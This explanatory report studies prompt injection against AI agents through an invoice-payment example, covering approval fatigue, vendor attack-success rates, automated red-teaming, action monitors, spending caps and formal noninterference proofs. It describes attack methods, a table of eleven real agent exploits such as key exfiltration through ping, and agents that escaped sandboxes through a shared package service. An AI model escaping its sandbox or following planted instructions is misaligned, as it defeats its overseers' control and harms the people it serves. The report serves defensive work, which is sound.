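| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's original limits and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
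| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The exact arguments are roughly what an effect-bound card shows, and people who saw them still approved over two-fifths of the harmful requests. One reason is that two-thirds of the violations were visible only in the history. The log helped with those, and stating the combined effect may have helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points, but with only 20 people per interface, the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the two interfaces did equally badly, with 7 of 30 requests approved in each.

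The participants also had reason to be alert, because half of the requests were harmful, whereas nearly all are harmless in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. In a more direct test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

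Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check that it sells as part of its product. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have felt they had little to lose. Even so, the decline within a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

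Users describe the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports fell into both groups.

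The survey also suggests why case B is hard for an attentive person. Respondents said they look more closely when a request is unexpected (63.6%) and are less willing to approve one that doesn't fit the task (67.3%). Dana expects a payment to this supplier, and the payment fits the task she set.

These problems predate agents, and Hossain and colleagues point to older research on security dialogs. Böhme and Köpsell reported in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. More encouragingly, Akhawe and Felt showed in 2013 that a browser warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

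#### Approval of actions nobody requested

People may also knowingly approve actions that go beyond the task. In the study by Yan described earlier, one group of 34 people approved or rejected each action of a simulated assistant based on a plain description. They approved 40.3% of the actions that nobody had requested. The rate ranged from 20.6% for a public post about the user's travels to 88.2% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight. No attacker was involved, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help, so not all of these approvals were errors. But they show that people often judge an action by whether it seems useful rather than whether they asked for it, and an attacker can make a harmful action seem useful.

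Trust in the agent makes this worse. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. The researchers suggest that people who have delegated a task think about whether it is finished, rather than about safety as they would with a suspicious email. They found that effective warnings interrupt the work and make the facts easy to check.

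### Prompts per day and errors that pass

Anthropic's refusal rates allow a rough estimate of how the number of prompts affects the number of errors. Suppose an agent asks a developer for approval *n* times a day on 250 working days a year, and 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. If *c* is the average share of dangerous requests that the developer refuses, the number approved in a year is

$$250 \times n \times 0.001 \times (1 - c)$$

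Assume the developer refuses 17% of dangerous requests in the first 50 prompts of a day and 5% after that. This simplifies Anthropic's results, which give rates only for early and late in a session.

| Prompts a day | Dangerous requests a year | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 50.0 | 4.0 | 46.0 |

Going from 10 prompts to 200 multiplies the approved errors by about 22. Most of that increase comes from the larger number of dangerous requests, and the rest comes from fatigue.

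Suppose the company keeps the agent's workload the same but cuts the prompts from 200 to 10 a day, so that the other 190 actions run without approval. If the remaining prompts include all 50 of the year's dangerous requests, the developer refuses 17% of them, or 8.5 a year instead of 4. If they include only a share *s* of those requests, the developer refuses 8.5*s*. The cut therefore reduces errors only if *s* is above 4/8.5, or about 47%, and below that it does worse than asking about everything.

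Even with perfect selection, 41.5 of the 50 dangerous requests would pass. Better information could help more. If the developer did as well as the participants in Hossain and colleagues' study who saw the combined effect, only about 12 would pass, though that rate is probably optimistic for someone who rarely sees a harmful request.

An attacker who can cause several requests gets several chances at approval, as with repeated fraudulent invoices. The gateway in *Approve What, Exactly?* limits how many requests an agent can make and locks it out after three refusals. With these limits, repeated requests still succeeded in 45% to 60% of simulated trials, compared with 100% without them. The researchers also audited frameworks and protocols, and none of the seven mechanisms they could test for such limits had any.

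### Which actions to ask about

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software then refuses the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Deleting a draft that the user can restore doesn't need approval, but a bank transfer may.

However, asking a person only makes sense if they can contribute something. Dana can help check a payment to a new account by phoning the supplier, but for a payment to the account on record, she can't check anything the software couldn't. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a policy of this kind, which asked only about amounts and new payees. The simulated approvers became more careless as prompts accumulated. Attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, compared with 35% when the agent asked about everything and 62%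 when it asked about nothing. Most of the successful attacks under the selective policy came from actions it allowed without a prompt. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue.

Standing permissions such as "allow similar" also reduce prompts, but they extend the effect of a mistake. In the simulated attack that extended an action to a new recipient, offering these permissions reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver was moderately attentive, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless.

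The timing of approval also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically complete a whole task before the user inspects the result, which is too late for a bank transfer. Users may consider a request more carefully if they are asked earlier, about the plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject plans for being poor rather than dangerous. But in case B, a plan to pay this week's approved supplier invoices would look correct, because the false account number appears only when the assistant reads the invoice.

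For case B, the company could instead require approval whenever the account on an invoice differs from the one in the supplier's record. The card could show both account numbers next to the supplier's phone number from the company's own files, and go to whoever deals with that supplier. Dana would then see few requests, each with a specific question she can answer by calling the supplier. If she approves the change without calling, the fraudster still gets the money, and the order carries a valid signature from her own phone.

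## Training, detection, monitoring and limits on loss

A company whose assistant pays invoices can assume that some false invoices will get past both the assistant and Dana, and try to make the resulting losses rarer or smaller. Developers train models to resist planted text. Classifiers and monitors check what an agent reads and what it proposes to do, and spending limits and delays reduce the cost of a mistake. These measures limit misdirection but don't eliminate it, so their value depends on how often they fail and how much each failure costs.

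### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, a model whose only purpose is to find prompt injections that work. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how GPT-Red and several defender models learn at the same time. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes the response and tries again, and earns a reward when a defender makes a real mistake. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they can't succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then uses these attacks to train the models it releases.

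In scenarios outside its training set, GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, far more often than human testers. One of its methods, "Fake Chain-of-Thought", worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, less than 10% of the time. OpenAI reports that the training did not make the newer model refuse legitimate requests more often.

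*OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists fraudulent payment instructions among its sample attacks. Training on such attacks could teach Dana's assistant to be suspicious of an email that demands an urgent transfer, and to ask whenever an account number changes. It cannot teach the assistant to tell a fraudulent invoice from an honest one with the same text.

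### Attack success rates in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of indirect prompt injection. In the first, Astra resisted GPT-Red's attacks in 99.79% of queries, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. These rates are averages across queries, so they don't show in how many scenarios a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so Astra may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

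The second test used attacks that the security company Gray Swan had collected in its own testing arenas earlier in 2026. The attacks cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, and they did not adapt to Astra. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario.

Anthropic reports a similar test of Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. Schneier quotes the results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, apparently without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. The table combines the two companies' figures.

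| Model | Attacks in the set | Success on 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | – | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because both companies tested it and got different results. They used different attack sets and possibly different set-ups, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% don't show which model is more robust.

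Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded Opus 5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included, so Opus 5's rates are a rough guide to the newer model. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Developers choose how to present these results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticised an earlier Anthropic card for reporting weaker resistance to injection beneath a reassuring headline, and found a similar pattern at OpenAI. Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison, which it says it funds and controls itself. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of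 the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models did nearly as well. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download.

The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attacks, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

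### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

For Opus 5, the probability *p* that a single attempt succeeds is 0.002. If fifteen attempts were independent, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. The measured rate was 2.0%.

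The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model tested with more attempts. The middle column gives its rates from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last column gives what the formula predicts from the first rate.

| Attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

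The attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never succeed in half of the scenarios and succeed 9.4% of the time in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only about 50%, because repeated attempts still fail in the safe half. The formula therefore overstates the risk when the attacks are fixed and the scenarios vary.

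A low attack success rate on one attempt can understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying for a week. If the attacker learns from each refusal, the tenth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that rely on the wording and layout of the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used in earlier sections, the attack success rate was as low as 1%. When a search program adapted the attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 95% for both. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

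The collapse of these defences shows that a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence about an attacker who knows the defence. Opus 5 and Astra might not fail as badly, because their training is more complex than these defences. Some developers test with adaptive attackers. In these tests of coding and computer use, Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's best models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). But it did worse than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's fixed attacks, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

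*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against a language model that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. The attacker tried to extract planted secrets from the target model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before delivery, prevented any secret from leaking, and it did so across 15,000 attacks.

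The filter searched for secrets that were known in advance, an advantage few companies would have. Such a filter can also block legitimate messages, as the one tested with DelegateGuard did.

### Checking what comes in and what goes out

A classifier scores each incoming email or web page by how much it resembles an attack. The company chooses a threshold and blocks or flags whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also more ordinary content.

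Because hostile emails are rare, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 emails are hostile, and the classifier flags 90% of the hostile emails and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 hostile emails and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged email in 12 is an attack. Someone who has to read every flagged email may soon pay as little attention as people who approve every prompt.

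Classifiers also miss attacks they are not built to detect. As described earlier, two of Meta's detectors performed close to chance on false claims of authority. The altered invoice in case B is even harder to detect because it may contain no instruction.

An action monitor examines the proposed action instead. Unlike a reference monitor with fixed rules, it can be a language model that judges whether an action fits the user's request. It can therefore catch actions that nobody wrote a rule against, but its judgments can also be wrong. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run.

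Anthropic's "auto mode" combines checks on incoming text with a review of risky actions. In a test of browser agents, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without these safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat reports that the safeguards reduced the attack success rate for the earlier Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%.

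The second result is good evidence that the safeguards help, because the unprotected model failed so often. But if the protected model's true failure rate were 2.3% per scenario, 129 independent scenarios would still produce no successful attacks about 5% of the time. The test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of around 2%, even for attacks like those it used.

A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what data it receives and when it checks that data. If it receives the payment order but not the supplier's record, it can't detect that the account has changed. If it reviews the log only after the bank has paid, it can't stop that payment, though it can help the company prevent later fraud.

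### The expected loss for the invoice assistant

A simple formula combines these measures. Suppose fraudsters make *N* attempts in a year. Let *s* be the share that mislead the agent, *m* the share of those that the monitor misses, and *C* the most that one misdirected payment can cost. The expected loss is at most

$$E = N \times s \times m \times C$$

Suppose Dana's company receives 100 invoices a year with false account numbers. The assistant has instructions to question changed accounts but still pays 20% of the false ones. The monitor misses 10% of those, and no single payment can exceed 5,000 euros. The expected loss is then at most

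$$100 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 \times 5000 = 10{,}000 \text{ euros a year}$$

All the rates here are invented for illustration. A company would have to measure *s* on altered invoices, because the rates in system cards mainly concern planted instructions. Replacing 20% with Opus 5's one-attempt rate of 0.2% would give 100 euros, but that result would not apply to an assistant that copies account numbers from invoices. Even for planted instructions, the developers' rates describe test environments, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that they are not the probability of a breach in real use.

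### One text that fools both the agent and the monitor

In the formula, *m* is the share of attacks that the monitor misses, counting only attacks that have already misled the agent. Companies are more likely to know the monitor's miss rate across all attacks. The two rates are the same only if the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's.

The assistant's errors and the monitor's may be closely related. For example, an email might say that the supplier has moved to a new bank and that Dana's colleague confirmed the account by phone on Monday. If the assistant accepts this story, a monitor that reads the same email may accept it too, especially if both run on the same model.

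Of the 100 false invoices, 20 mislead the assistant. Suppose the monitor, tested on all 100, misses 10. If its mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, it misses about 2 of the 20. But all 10 could be among the 20, since the most persuasive invoices fool both. The monitor would then miss half of the attacks that reach it, and the expected loss would be

$$100 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 \times 5000 = 50{,}000 \text{ euros a year}$$

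The company would have underestimated its loss by a factor of five, although both rates it measured were correct. It can avoid this error by testing the agent and the monitor together and counting the payments that get past both.

Withholding the email from the monitor reduces the overlap. If the monitor received only Dana's request, the proposed payment and the supplier's record, the story about the phone call would never reach it. But without the supplier's explanation, it would also block or flag honest changes of account.

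Errors can also coincide across companies. If 1,000 companies use the same model, a text that misdirects one assistant may misdirect them all. An average annual loss of 100 euros per company could mean that 20 companies lose 5,000 euros each every year, or that all 1,000 lose 5,000 euros each in one year out of 50. An insurer would need much larger reserves in the second case.

### Caps, delays and reversal

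A hard cap limits losses even when the agent and the monitor make the same mistakes. Suppose the company's payment software limits the total sent to newly added accounts to 10,000 euros a month. Even if all 100 false invoices fooled both the assistant and the monitor, the company would lose at most 120,000 euros in a year, compared with 500,000 euros under the per-payment limit alone. The software adds up amounts and doesn't read emails, so a persuasive story has no effect on it.

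This holds only if every payment goes through the software, the agent can't change the limit or mark a new account as old, and the software counts orders that arrive at the same moment. The cap also affects honest suppliers, because once real account changes use up the month's allowance, later ones have to wait. A fraudster could also use up the allowance on purpose.

A cap also has to be tight enough to be useful. In one OpenAI test, GPT-Red attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent. According to The Hacker News, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to the 50-cent minimum, and to order a new $100 item and offer it at the same price. That minimum still allowed the machine's owner to lose up to $99.50 on the new item.

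A delay helps if someone can discover the fraud before the money leaves. The company could hold every payment to a new account for three days and call the supplier in the meantime. If these calls exposed half the frauds, the expected loss would fall from 10,000 euros to 5,000. Without a call or some other check, the delay would only postpone the loss. Emailing the supplier would be a poor check if the fraudster controlled its mailbox.

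Whether a company can reverse an agent's action depends on the action's effect. It can restore a deleted file if the agent had no permission to delete the backup. It may recover a payment if the money is still in the receiving account, but a fraudster has a strong incentive to move it quickly. It cannot make people forget a secret that the agent has published. For payments and disclosures, holding the action before it takes effect is usually safer than trying to undo it.

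### When an average is the wrong measure

Expected loss is a reasonable guide when losses are small, frequent and roughly independent, because the total over several years then stays close to the average. It works poorly for a single irreversible action with very large consequences.

Suppose the assistant could also move the company's entire reserve of 5 million euros, and an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making it do so. The expected loss is 5,000 euros a year, half the loss from false invoices in the first calculation. But the company can absorb several false invoices, whereas losing its reserve could bankrupt it. The chance of losing the reserve within ten years is about 1%. The expected losses make the two risks look comparable because they don't account for a bankrupt company being unable to make up the loss later.

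Such a small probability is also hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those tested.

Instructions to the model can reduce the risk further, but the model may not follow them. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's guide for the model, which followed GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, suggests prompts that tell it to check in before irreversible actions. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of cases without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, and in 4.3% with one.

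For the reserve, the company should therefore consider the largest possible loss and whether the assistant can cause it. It could let the assistant prepare a transfer from the reserve but deny it access to the credential needed to submit the transfer. It could also keep the reserve in an account that the payment software cannot access.

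## What a verifiable closure would have to show

The assistant can work without the credential for the reserve, but it needs some authority over payments to pay suppliers. To claim that nobody can misdirect those payments, the company has to state exactly what an outsider must not be able to change.

### Noninterference

The strictest candidate is noninterference, which *Noninterference with Local Policies* (2012) traces to work by Goguen and Meseguer in the early 1980s. *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2020) states it for labeled data: changing an input can alter an output only if the policy lets information flow from the input's label to the output's label. For an agent, this means that untrusted input never changes its privileged actions, such as payments. Let *x* be all the trusted input, including Dana's request and the company's own records. Let *u* and *u′* be any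 two versions of the untrusted input, and let *A* be the resulting sequence of privileged actions. Then

$$A(x, u) = A(x, u') \quad \text{for all } x, u, u'$$

An outsider controls only *u*, so under noninterference the assistant makes the same payments it would have made after reading harmless mail, whatever the outsider writes. The assistant may still make mistakes, but the outsider cannot cause them. Noninterference therefore prevents misdirection by planted instructions, false values and false claims.

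It also prevents the assistant from doing its job. Suppose a supplier might honestly bill 4,800 or 5,200 euros this week, depending on what it delivered, and only the emailed invoice gives the amount. Dana's request is the same in both cases, so noninterference requires the assistant to ignore the invoice and make the same payment in both.

A language model can respond differently to the same text, so for real agents the formula has to compare probabilities. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands define a programming language for agents and prove a probabilistic version of noninterference for every program in it, including programs that run code written by a model. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their version allows untrusted input to affect whether a run finishes, but if every run finishes, the trusted results must have the same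 probabilities whatever the untrusted input is. In such a system, an attacker might be able to stop Dana's payments but could not redirect them.

### Endorsement as a controlled exception

Endorsement is an explicit, checked decision to let untrusted data influence a trusted action. If *E*(*x*, *u*) stands for the endorsed part of the untrusted input, a weaker property still allows the assistant to pay invoices:

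$$E(x, u) = E(x, u') \implies A(x, u) = A(x, u')$$

Two inboxes that yield the same endorsed values must lead to the same actions, so an attacker can influence the actions only through *E*. If *E* has at most *k* possible values for a given *x*, the attacker can choose among at most *k* courses of action. A reviewer can examine each one if *k* is 5, but not if the endorsed value can be any account number.

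Garby and his co-authors give an example with a small *k*, in which an agent answers an email and uses the email's category as the subject line. A quarantined model picks the category, and the program maps the model's answer to one of a few fixed tags before endorsing the tag. An attacker can change which tag is chosen but cannot write the text of the subject line. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot create a way for secrets to leak, because it changes only a value's trust label, not its secrecy label.

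The researchers also measured how endorsement affects ordinary tasks and attacks. Three of the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which is impossible without endorsement. When they removed endorsement, the number of successful ordinary runs fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. With endorsement, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

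The low rate is partly due to the benchmark. In about two-thirds of the test cases, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in the agent's plan, so it would have failed even without labels. Attacks succeeded in two of the remaining 423 runs because the program had endorsed a document that an outsider could write. That cause matters more than the rate, which is still low. Garby and his co-authors note that three other systems have trouble with similar cases, and regard such cases as a general limit of information-flow defences.

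Every exception therefore needs its own justification. *SPA* (2026) argues that when a system has detailed rules for each tool, its guarantees depend on each rule being correct and complete, instead of on one uniform rule about flows. The check behind an exception can also be weak. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate call to a language model decides whether the agent may release a message, which puts a model's judgement back in the trusted base.

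### Eleven attacks and three open problems

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper from May 2026 that has since undergone revision, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents using five established principles:

- least privilege;
- tamper resistance, which protects the trusted base from changes;
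- complete mediation, which means checking every request;
- secure information flow;
- a design that allows for human error.

By the paper's classification, all eleven attacks violated secure information flow. The last column lists the other principles.

| Attack | What the planted text led to | Also violated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | The app stored an instruction and sent later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance |
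| Claude Code | The agent sent secret keys out through `ping`, a command that needed no approval | Least privilege |
| Microsoft Copilot | A link that the user clicked carried hidden private data | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, open port | The agent put its whole file system on the public internet | Least privilege |
| Devin, secrets | The agent sent passwords and keys to the attacker's server | Least privilege |
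| Cursor | A support ticket led the agent to leak secrets from a code repository | Least privilege |
| Amp | The agent changed its own settings to allow the attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | A script ran in the user's browser and stole the login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A tool printed control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
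| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal details into the attacker's web page | Human error |
| AI ClickFix | The agent pasted a hidden command into a terminal and ran it | Least privilege, human error |

The classification is approximate. For example, the paper's description of the memory attack also lists excessive privilege as a cause, but its summary omits that cause. The analysis is also retrospective, since nobody built the proposed defences and repeated the attacks. All eleven attacks used planted instructions, so they provide little evidence about case B, where the invoice contains only a false account number.

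The paper identifies three open problems. First, developers have no proven way to make a model separate instructions from data, and even perfect separation would not keep false data out of tool arguments. Second, they cannot reliably turn a request in ordinary language into a formal policy. Third, they cannot trace which inputs influenced a model's output. An architecture can work around the first and third problems by keeping the model away from consequential decisions. The second problem would remain because someone still has to decide which actions are allowed.

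### Requirements for a proof

A proof that payments cannot be misdirected has to cover more than the formula with endorsement, which assumes that the trusted input is correct, that the software behaves as described and that *A* includes every action that matters. None of the agent systems described so far meets all seven requirements below.

#### A machine-checkable statement of the intended effects

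*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to derive rules that software can check. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method used in aviation. Developers list the people a system affects, what those people value, and how the system's behaviour could harm them. They then write requirements to prevent the serious harms and turn those requirements into formal specifications.

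Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The researchers derive two specifications. An email must not contain data that is private to anyone other than its recipient, and after every change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each attendee. Software outside the agent would forbid some actions, require others, allow harmless ones and ask the user about uncertain ones.

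The researchers modelled this design in Alloy, a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the policies, Alloy quickly found leaks. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the attendees. This result doesn't cover longer sequences, and it applies only to a model of the software because the researchers have not built the enforcement program. The result also relies on labels such as "private". Doshi and colleagues want MCP to require tools to supply these labels, but leave open how a company could trust labels from an unknown vendor.

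The calendar specifications also show that a proof can be correct without ruling out misdirection. If an outsider persuades the agent to move an important meeting, the agent still satisfies both specifications as long as it notifies everyone and reveals nothing private. To exclude this attack, a specification would have to define which meetings the agent may move, and for whom.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests an ideal test for translating a request into a policy: the policy should allow exactly the actions the request allows, in every situation the agent can reach. Software cannot fully check this, because ordinary language is ambiguous. In Dana's request, someone has to define "approved", "this week's" and "invoices" before a proof can begin. Doshi and colleagues favour agents with one narrow task because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that does everything.

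#### An authentic source for every fact

The company has to know who can write each fact that a payment depends on. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* counts a source as trusted only if the attacker cannot write to it, which excludes a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders. A company's internal storage can also fail this test. In the attack on ChatGPT's memory, a web page or document could plant text in a store that the app treated as the user's preferences.

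*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authentication establishes only where data came from. A supplier's signature on an invoice would therefore not show whether Dana's company had ordered the goods.

#### A check on every path to an effect

The developers of Claude Code had overlooked the `ping` command in the table as a way to leak data. It tests a network connection, but looking up an address also sends that address to an outside server, so an attacker could hide a stolen key in it.

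A larger failure occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face during internal tests. According to the position paper, no outside attacker directed them. The agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access. OpenAI had blocked direct connections, but the agents could all reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which made outside requests on their behalf. They used it to reach the internet and to exchange messages between sandboxes.

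For payments, the easiest way to meet this requirement is to give the bank credential only to the software that performs the check. The company also has to look for indirect paths, such as the supplier list in the opening section.

#### A small trusted base proved correct

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Its developers have machine-checked proofs that its C code does exactly what its specification says. Further proofs show that one program cannot change another's data or learn its secrets without authorization. The seL4 project reports no functional error in about 10,000 lines of verified code since it finished the first proof in 2009. In the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the code that starts the kernel. The project is describing its own product, but it would have little reason to invent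 the defects.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions on which the proofs depend. They include the correctness of the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or behave properly. NICTA (2013), the research organisation where the work took place, presented the information-flow proof with such devices disabled and device interrupts turned off. The proof does not cover timing, so a program might still reveal a secret through how long its operations take. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes work to close that gap.

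Proofs of this kind take a lot of work. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that the information-flow proof for 8,830 lines of C ran to 27,756 lines and took about 51 person-months. That work was in addition to the earlier proof that the code was correct.

If Dana's company ran its payment gateway and its agent as separate programs on seL4, the kernel's proof could rule out the agent changing the gateway's memory. But the proof doesn't cover suppliers or invoices, so a gateway that accepts any account number from an email could still pay fraudsters. The company would need a separate proof about the gateway, which is feasible if the gateway's code is short and its rules are precise. A language model could not replace the gateway, because no formal specification defines which actions the model should allow.

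#### Guarantees that survive composition

As an earlier section showed, three CaMeL agents can leak data together even though each follows its own plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a similar failure inside a single agent. CaMeL's policy-checking interpreter runs within an ordinary loop that retries after an error. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and the loop can retry until it has revealed the whole secret.

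The theorem in that paper covers every program in its language, so developers can combine such programs without a new proof. But the theorem assumes all data sources are part of the program, which is not true of a real mailbox or bank, so the company would have to show that each outside service meets the assumptions made about it. For example, if the payment agent assumes that outsiders cannot change the supplier register, no other agent may update the register from incoming email.

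#### A rule for observable sinks

Noninterference is also too strict for secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an assistant that sends its user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting, so its replies depend on private data by design. The paper therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An injection counts as a leak only if it lets the attacker distinguish secrets that no input to the reference agent would let them distinguish. By this test, sending the user's availability is not a leak, but adding a password-reset code to the reply is.

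The paper proves that a simple rule is enough for agents with a fixed plan. By the time the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor must have withdrawn every tool an injection could call, and it must never restore them. The result assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule set in advance. The rule also limits what the agent can do. For example, an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message cannot reply.

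A proof also needs an explicit assumption about what the attacker can observe. Suppose a user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injected instruction makes the agent try to send a secret instead. The monitor blocks the secret unless it happens to be identical to the approved reply, in which case the message goes out one step early. An attacker who sees only the message learns nothing new, but one who also measures its timing learns whether the secret matches the reply.

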